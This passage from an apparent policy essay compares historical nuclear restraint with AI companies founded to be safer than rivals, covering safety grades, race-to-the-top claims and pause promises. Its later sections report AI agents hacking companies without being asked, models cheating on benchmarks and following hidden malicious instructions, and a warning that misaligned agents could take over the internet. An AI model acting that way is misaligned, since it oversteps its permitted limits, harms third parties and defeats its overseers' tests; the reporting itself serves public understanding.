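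Testing stopped only as the Cold War ended. The last Soviet test was in 1990, and in October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt. In 1992 Congress voted for a nine-month American pause against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. He signed the bill because it also paid for a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and an election was close. Bill Clinton extended the pause, and the laboratories turned to computer models and experiments without a nuclear explosion. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions but has never come into force.

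### The unverified cuts of 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow briefly seized power from Gorbachev. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the attempted coup convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious danger. He was especially concerned about tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields and ships. Thousands of them were scattered across a country that was breaking up.

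On 27 September he announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons in all. He would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar measures (Klotz, Koch and Miller, *Unfinished Business*, 2011). He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, mines and tactical missile warheads, and to put naval weapons into central storage. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin also promised to destroy a third of Russia's naval tactical weapons and half of those carried by aircraft. Together these promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

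The governments moved remarkably fast, given that they usually argued for years over a treaty. Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Bush telephoned foreign leaders too late for detailed consultation. Gorbachev was a little cautious but positive, and approved a public statement that Bush was optimistic about the Soviet response.

Both sides made the promises easily because neither wanted most of the weapons. A study for Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery, which was expensive, unreliable and largely made obsolete by accurate conventional weapons. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had blocked the idea until the coup. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, found that Moscow's reasons closely matched the American ones, above all a fear of losing control of tactical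 weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bush's speech gave Gorbachev a public reason to collect weapons he wanted back anyway, and made doing so easier to defend at home because the Americans were giving up something too.

The initiatives had no inspections, and neither side told the other how many weapons it started with. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. That gap of about 10,000 is several times the number of ground-launched weapons that Bush promised to destroy. The initiatives were even looser than the Biological Weapons Convention, which was at least legally binding.

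The Americans finished withdrawing their weapons in mid-1992 and had destroyed the artillery shells by 2003. But the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* points out that Bush pledged to keep weapons off ships only in "normal circumstances", so the United States could put them back in a crisis. It also kept warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage until it decided in 2010 to retire them, and it still has about 100 air-dropped nuclear bombs in Europe.

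Russia brought all the Soviet tactical weapons home from the other republics by May 1992, which removed the danger that had worried both governments most. How many it then destroyed is much less clear. Russian officials reported great progress, but American officials have accused Russia of keeping some ground-launched warheads it had promised to eliminate. Russia's army was weak in the 1990s, which made tactical nuclear weapons more valuable to it, and in 1996 the military proposed reversing the 1991 pledges if it had to respond to NATO's expansion. American estimates now put the stockpile at between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads, far fewer than the Soviet Union had, even if Russia has broken some of its pledges.

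### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa decided to build a nuclear deterrent in the late 1970s. Soviet-backed Cuban troops had arrived in Angola in 1975, and apartheid had left the country without a reliable ally. Its leaders feared an invasion or a Soviet-supported war on their borders, and they meant the weapon to frighten the United States into intervening. They planned to keep the bombs secret unless the danger became severe, then tell Western governments about them, and test one if that did not bring help.

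By the end of the 1980s the South African government had six bombs and part of a seventh. NTI estimates that each bomb contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb.

By then the reason for the bombs was disappearing. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and South Africa agreed to give up control of neighbouring Namibia. The Soviet Union was also losing interest in African wars. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, wanted to end apartheid and his country's isolation, and the bombs were an obstacle to ending that isolation. On 26 February 1990 he ordered their destruction. VeSPoTec's *Disarmament dividend* (2025), a German research group's summary of work by the historian Robin Möser, stresses both domestic politics and the government's view that the region had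 become safer.

Many observers suspect that white leaders, who expected to lose power to the African National Congress (ANC), disarmed partly because they did not want it to inherit nuclear weapons. De Klerk denied this. If the suspicion is right, South Africa's leaders gave up the bomb partly because they believed nobody else could be trusted with it and could no longer be sure of keeping it themselves.

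South Africa took its bombs apart in secret and burned many of the records. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only afterwards, on 10 July 1991, and agreed that September to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes how its authors and other inspectors checked the country's declared nuclear material from that November. The declaration did not mention bombs, but the inspectors found highly enriched uranium, about 400 kilograms according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which is close to what seven bombs would need.

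To find out whether South Africa was hiding more, they had to work out how much its enrichment plants could have produced. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. An enrichment plant divides it into a small amount of rich product and a large amount of waste. The uranium-235 that goes in has to equal what comes out, so if F kilograms go in, the amount of product is

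P = F × (natural share − waste share) / (product share − waste share)

Suppose a plant takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium and separates it into product containing 90% uranium-235 and waste containing 0.45%. It would make 583 kilograms of product, but only 516 kilograms if the waste actually contained 0.48%. An error of 0.03 percentage points in the records is therefore enough to hide, or falsely suggest, one bomb's worth of uranium.

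In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" at two plants, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, but it still said nothing publicly about weapons. Hints leaked, and the ANC pressed for full disclosure. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Inspectors then visited the weapons sites, interviewed staff and compared the surviving records with the uranium they had found. South African History Online reports that officials gave them thousands of pages of documents. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that the bombs were gone.

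South Africa also had secret chemical and biological weapons programmes, but international inspectors verified the end of only the nuclear one, as *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes. Conditions for the nuclear inspection were unusually favourable, because the government had decided to disarm three years before it told the inspectors about the bombs, and it wanted to be believed. A government with something to hide could have used the missing records as an excuse.

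### How many countries stopped

Historians disagree about how common this kind of restraint is, partly because they disagree about what counts as a nuclear weapons programme. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored having one, and ten that acquired deliverable nuclear weapons. His publisher's summary of the paper gives 17 as the number that launched a programme, but another published summary gives 16.

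Of the 31 countries, 21 never got a bomb, but 14 or 15 of those never went beyond exploring. Only six or seven launched a programme and ended up without a weapon. Of the ten that succeeded, only South Africa gave up its arsenal. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union and did not fully control them.

Political scientists often use the definitions of exploring and pursuing nuclear weapons that Sonali Singh and Christopher Way proposed in 2004. A country explores them if its leaders authorise a look at the option, or if defence agencies become involved in the research. It pursues them if it goes further, for instance if its cabinet decides to build them or if it works on technology that has no other use. Some cases are hard to classify. Jo and Gartzke do not count Australia, because they treat its work with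 Britain in the 1950s as a British project, or Egypt, because its ambitions never became a programme. Researchers who use a looser definition count more programmes, and therefore find more examples of countries that stopped.

Not all of these countries stopped by choice. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their efforts. Sweden, by contrast, abandoned its plans after a long public debate. The totals show that most countries that consider nuclear weapons never build them, but we can't infer from them how many would have held back while a dangerous rival was building.

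### Which kinds of restraint lasted

| Restraint | Response | Could others detect a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Both superpowers stopped | Explosions, but not preparations | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Copied, then made into a treaty | Yes | Still in force |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 | United States kept testing | Most tests | Ended after more than 18 months |
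| Tactical weapons cuts, 1991 | Copied in eight days | Mostly not | Largely kept by the United States, partly by Russia |
| South African disarmament, 1990 | No nuclear rival | Only with inspectors | Has lasted |
| American test halt, 1992 | Other major powers had stopped by 1996 | All but very small tests | Still in place in 2026 |

Being able to detect cheating helped restraint last, but it was neither sufficient nor necessary. Atmospheric tests were as easy to detect in 1961 as in 1963, yet the testing moratorium collapsed in 1961 while the 1963 test ban lasted. Both sides carried out a large part of the 1991 arms cuts even though the cuts were almost impossible to verify.

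How much each side wanted what it had given up better explains whether restraint lasted. In 1961 both superpowers had new designs waiting to be tested. By 1963 they had just finished large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground. In 1991 most generals on both sides could do without nuclear artillery. Promises were less reliable where the weapons became more useful again, as in Russia in the 1990s.

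The effect of a changed threat is harder to separate from other causes, because nearly all the lasting restraint began between 1990 and 1992, when the Cold War ended, military budgets fell and reformers came to power. Any of these could explain it. The threat that matters is the one a government perceives, so *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) counts as adversaries only countries that a government itself saw as direct threats. The American bomb project continued after the German threat ended in 1945 because its leaders had found other uses for the weapon, while South Africa's leaders had no other use for theirs.

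Domestic politics mostly determined when governments acted. De Klerk's reforms, the failed coup in Moscow and a particle accelerator in Texas each created an opportunity for restraint that strategic considerations alone might not have created. Opportunities that depend on who holds office can also disappear when the officeholders change.

### Testing and arms control in 2026

The American and Russian halts to testing have lasted more than 30 years without a treaty in force. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017. In January 2026, the time since that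 test became the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945, according to Lendon's *Good news* (2026).

Three months earlier, Donald Trump had ordered American officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that he gave the order to the wrong department and that some listeners thought he meant missile tests. A week after the order, Vladimir Putin told his military to prepare for nuclear tests. Russia says it will test if the United States does. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty, warned that new nuclear tests could have a domino effect (Kommersant, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*).

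The United States has a selfish reason not to resume full nuclear tests. It has carried out 1,030 tests and China only 45. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the Americans resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Eisenhower's science advisers made the same argument in 1958, and it holds only as long as Washington thinks the others have really stopped. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to Trevithick (2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*), the experiment imitated decoupling, the trick that had troubled the negotiators of 1959.

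Limits on the weapons themselves have not lasted as well. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for a time, but the Americans did not want to restrain themselves while China was expanding its arsenal, as Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* explains. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were not holding any talks (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

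China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits, but the United States wants China included from the beginning. In October 2026 the Americans were seeking a smaller step, reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no concrete agreement on nuclear arms, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Their joint statement promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits on weapons and does not mention testing (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

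## AI companies founded to be safer than their rivals

Since 2015, AI researchers who distrusted the leading company have started another one at least four times. Physicists who distrusted their government's handling of nuclear weapons could resign or protest, but they had no equivalent option.

### DeepMind and the hope of a single team

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. In 2011, Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers in one team, which would then have nobody to race against, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of a book about him.

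Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and promised to set up an ethics board. The Guardian asked about the board repeatedly, but DeepMind would not say who sat on it or what it discussed. In January 2016 Hassabis said only that the board had met and that its business was confidential.

Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, distrusted its new owner, Google. In 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that their conversations helped motivate Musk to create OpenAI. This is Musk's version, given in a lawsuit against a competitor.

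### "Someone other than Google"

The lawsuit also made the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first."

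Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, and thought it could attract many of the 50 best researchers. He argued that others would build AI anyway and that his project would do it more safely, but he didn't estimate how a new competitor might affect the pace of development. In November he planned bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

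The founders were more tactful in public. OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015 said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." The statement did not present Google as a danger, but Fortune (2015) took it as a sign that the founders worried about commercial interests guiding research at companies such as Google and Facebook.

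Musk was blunter in private, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy." Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as recalling his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship."

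Musk thought the chance that DeepMind would create a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind did not create one in that time, but with a probability that low, this doesn't show the forecast was wrong. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." Groves reasoned similarly about Germany in 1944. Overestimating a competitor is harmful, however, if it makes you hurry and the competitor then hurries too.

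It is harder to say whether the founders were right about DeepMind's motives. Musk saw a single team as a route to dictatorship, while Hassabis saw it as a way to avoid a race. The book says that Musk and Reid Hoffman, another of OpenAI's backers, had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX, and that Hassabis was angry because they used what they heard there to double-cross him. A single team was probably never realistic, since Facebook and Baidu were already building their own laboratories. DeepMind's secrecy about its board also gave outsiders little reason to trust the company, and the founding of OpenAI ended any remaining chance of finding out whether one team could have worked.

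### The same complaint against OpenAI

Within a few years, people were leaving OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. Musk left in 2018. The following year, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which its lawyers later argued was the only viable way to compete with Google DeepMind and others, according to Coinlive. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late (Fox Business, *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety.

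Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and try to set an example. Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believed that the overall risk would be lower if Anthropic built AI carefully than if the company did not exist.

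Musk launched xAI in July 2023, about four months after signing an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. He argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would be safer than OpenAI's or Google's, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company promised to protect safety from short-term commercial pressure and to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

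Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without products, the company gave customers and the press little to compare with its rivals' products, so its plan relied mainly on building a safe superintelligence first.

### What the newcomers added to the race

Critics object that each of these companies brought more talent and money into the field and made everyone go faster. OpenAI's emails are good evidence for this.

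On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone there and asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had offered its founding researchers $175,000 each, and it added $100,000 the day after the launch. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Musk also raised the planned funding figure from $100 million to a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI wouldn't sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook.

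By July 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they had to lead the field to make AGI safe. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year to be in the business of building safe AGI. He wanted to increase its specialised processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage."

OpenAI also helped DeepMind, the rival it feared. In an update that month, Sutskever reported as good news that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's published algorithms. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted had warned Musk that publishing everything was dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

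Some of this activity would have happened anyway. Many of the people OpenAI hired would otherwise have worked for Google or Facebook, and a researcher changing employers doesn't necessarily speed up the field. But bidding wars and billion-dollar pledges also attract new people and investors. Nobody has measured how much of the later growth came from competition between these companies and how much came from the technology itself.

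Anthropic has since become one of the fastest companies in the field. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

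Amodei says the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He therefore claims credit for copying by rivals (t in the entry inequality), not for displacing them (q).

Amodei describes how other companies come to copy Anthropic's practices. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and people who care about it apply for jobs there. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

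Recruits ought to have real influence because the companies compete hard for them. But the only evidence for the effect is Amodei's recollection, and he does not identify the practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism but suspects some candidates may cite a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

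Hiring careful people from rivals can also make those rivals less careful. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks. His departure embarrassed OpenAI and may have pushed it to do better, but the company also lost a senior critic.

### Did rivals copy, and why?

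In the Fridman interview, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. He said that this work drew people to Anthropic and that rivals then set up their own teams. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do have such teams. But Chris Olah, who leads the work at Anthropic, had already done pioneering interpretability research at Google and then at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore did not introduce its rivals to the subject, though it probably made it more fashionable.

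Written safety frameworks, in which a company says what dangers it will test for and how it will respond, are a stronger example. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline companies had agreed to at a summit in Seoul.

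The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that these five companies had updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and America approached. Four others, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, still had none, although they had had almost three years to follow their rivals' example, which suggests that example alone was not enough.

The quickest case of one company copying another's safety commitment came in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', without waiting for rivals to do the same. OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praised both companies but found that neither had delivered everything it promised, because access on that scale is expensive and exposes trade secrets. In December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described OpenAI as allowing "at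 least some form of embedded evaluators."

OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Its agents had attacked another company that summer, and it needed to win back trust. The White House then supported similar steps in a voluntary accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic's example probably affected the timing and form of OpenAI's promise, but OpenAI might have had to accept outside scrutiny anyway.

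Anthropic followed OpenAI in at least one case, the publication of a full whistleblowing policy. The institute's 2025 index listed OpenAI as the only company that had published one, which it did after journalists exposed its restrictive exit agreements. By mid-2026 Anthropic had published one too, but the other seven companies had not.

Safety practices that lose a company business seem to spread less easily. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it was concerned about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and would not allow unrestricted use of its model. xAI committed to military work "without ideological constraints." Anthropic's limits also still allowed many uses. When reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not cross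 Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

Companies can also copy each other in abandoning restraints. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the same four companies weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." If a leading company's example is as powerful as Amodei says, its bad examples should be powerful too, and its influence on rivals could be negative.

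### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was delaying the release of Claude, its chatbot. In March 2023 the company said that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its leaders have since said they feared that a release would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google hurried to respond. Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

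This was unilateral restraint, and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market. It may have postponed the public race by some months. It also gives some support to the replacement argument, since a rival released a comparable product by the end of the year.

But the decision could not have started a race to the top. Anthropic had not told the public about the unreleased chatbot, so no recruit or customer could have asked OpenAI to show the same patience, and OpenAI could not have reciprocated. An announcement might have helped, though rivals might also have learned from it that a good chatbot was possible, much as Soviet physicists learned from the American hydrogen bomb tests that a much larger explosion was possible.

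### Setting an example from second place

Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, Anthropic encourages other companies to join both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, and because a company could lead on safety without trying to build the most capable models.

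Amodei partly agrees. He writes that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully, and he concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The disagreement is therefore about the size of these effects. Dropping to second place would reduce both, and it makes sense if the harm from speeding up the field falls by more than the benefit of the race to the top.

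Neither man offers an estimate. Mowshowitz's case is strongest for practices that rivals can copy from a document, such as a safety framework, because the rank of the company that wrote it hardly matters. Amodei's is strongest for recruitment, because many of the best researchers want to work on the best models. But a company in second place can do harm too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that can see its rivals' capabilities takes less care the closer the second team gets. To relieve much of that pressure, a company would have to be clearly behind, or openly willing to stay behind.

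Amodei replies more generally that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that developing AI means rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards, and the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully its developers train and inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI may be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

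This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all developers are equally dangerous, because it gives a reason to expect that the entrant's own risk, h, can be lower than the rival's, r. It does not show that Anthropic has achieved this, or that the difference outweighs the speed Anthropic adds. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time.

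Amodei also relies on displacement more than his definition of the race to the top suggests. One of his reasons for not stopping is that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," which applies the safest-developer belief to countries instead of companies.

### Grading the companies

The *AI Safety Index* is the most systematic outside comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. The institute sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains.

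Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. They decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains for an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which appears in the report as a C in one place and a C+ in another, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

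Three of the companies founded out of distrust are on the list, so we can compare each with a rival that its founders distrusted.

| New company | Distrusted rival | Overall scores | Grades for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 2.28 and 2.01 | D+ and D |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2.66 and 2.28 | D+ and D+ |
| xAI | OpenAI | 0.65 and 2.28 | F and D+ |

By this measure, Anthropic's founders have the strongest claim to having built a safer company, and OpenAI's founders have a weaker one. Musk's newest company is far behind OpenAI, and the institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

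The last column, where Anthropic and OpenAI tie, matters most for the belief in being the safest developer, because it covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. According to the report, companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that is right, r − h is close to zero among the leaders, and one leader displacing another would achieve very little.

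The index has obvious weaknesses. The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume it is true. It cannot see some critical practices, such as how much a company spends protecting its models from theft. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so part of the score measures cooperation with the institute and agreement with its views.

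Tests of the models themselves produce a different ranking. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On one, which measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two other Google models best resisted hidden malicious instructions, following them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Which company looks safest therefore depends on the danger and on which of its models are tested. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so other groups should check a result that favours OpenAI.

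### What the models did in 2026

The index's evidence stops just before embarrassing disclosures by four of the companies it graded. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. In August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a mistake in setting up a test, which had given the model internet access. In September Google reported that its Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

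The research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It found similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

These incidents show that none of the four companies could reliably keep its models within the limits of a test. They are much less useful for ranking the companies, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard each company looked and how much it was willing to admit. A company that never searched its records might appear to have done better than all four. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI's announcement. Google disclosed its cases only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

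Many of the incidents also happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. The index gives companies credit for such tests, so a company that tests more may get a better grade and have more accidents.

Amodei calls the Hugging Face attack more severe than the others, including Anthropic's. He has an interest in saying so, though OpenAI's case did involve a large group of agents working together. He also warns against taking comfort because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

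If he is right, the damage so far has been small more because the models' abilities are limited than because anyone's precautions are good. A count of past incidents cannot show what a more capable model would do, and a C+ for published policies and test results cannot be converted into a probability of disaster. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not even measure how safely today's models behave in use.

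A clean record would not prove that a company is safer than its rivals. A company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years, and a company with a 5% chance each year still has a 77% chance. Amodei advises every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, whatever it believes about its own safety.

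## AI companies' promises to pause

Outsiders cannot tell from a company's record how dangerous its next model will be, but they can read what it has promised to do about the danger. Leading AI companies have made such promises since 2018. Most of the early ones required a company to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. By early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all added terms that took competition into account.

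### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project." The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

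OpenAI asked for nothing in return for its promise to join a careful rival. A company that cares more about the outcome than about who wins should be willing to make this promise, because it leaves one fewer competitor at the most dangerous time. The promise also implies that evidence about a rival could overturn a company's belief that it is the safest developer.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and people tend to think their own motives are better than other people's. OpenAI's founders had distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, so neither company was an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. The clause also applied only if the rival was likely to finish first, so OpenAI would never have to step aside if it stayed ahead. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge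 of AI capabilities" to be effective.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause as one way it had tried to give itself the right incentives. In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise (Euronews, 2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so it is unclear whether the company considers the promise binding.

### Pausing whatever rivals do

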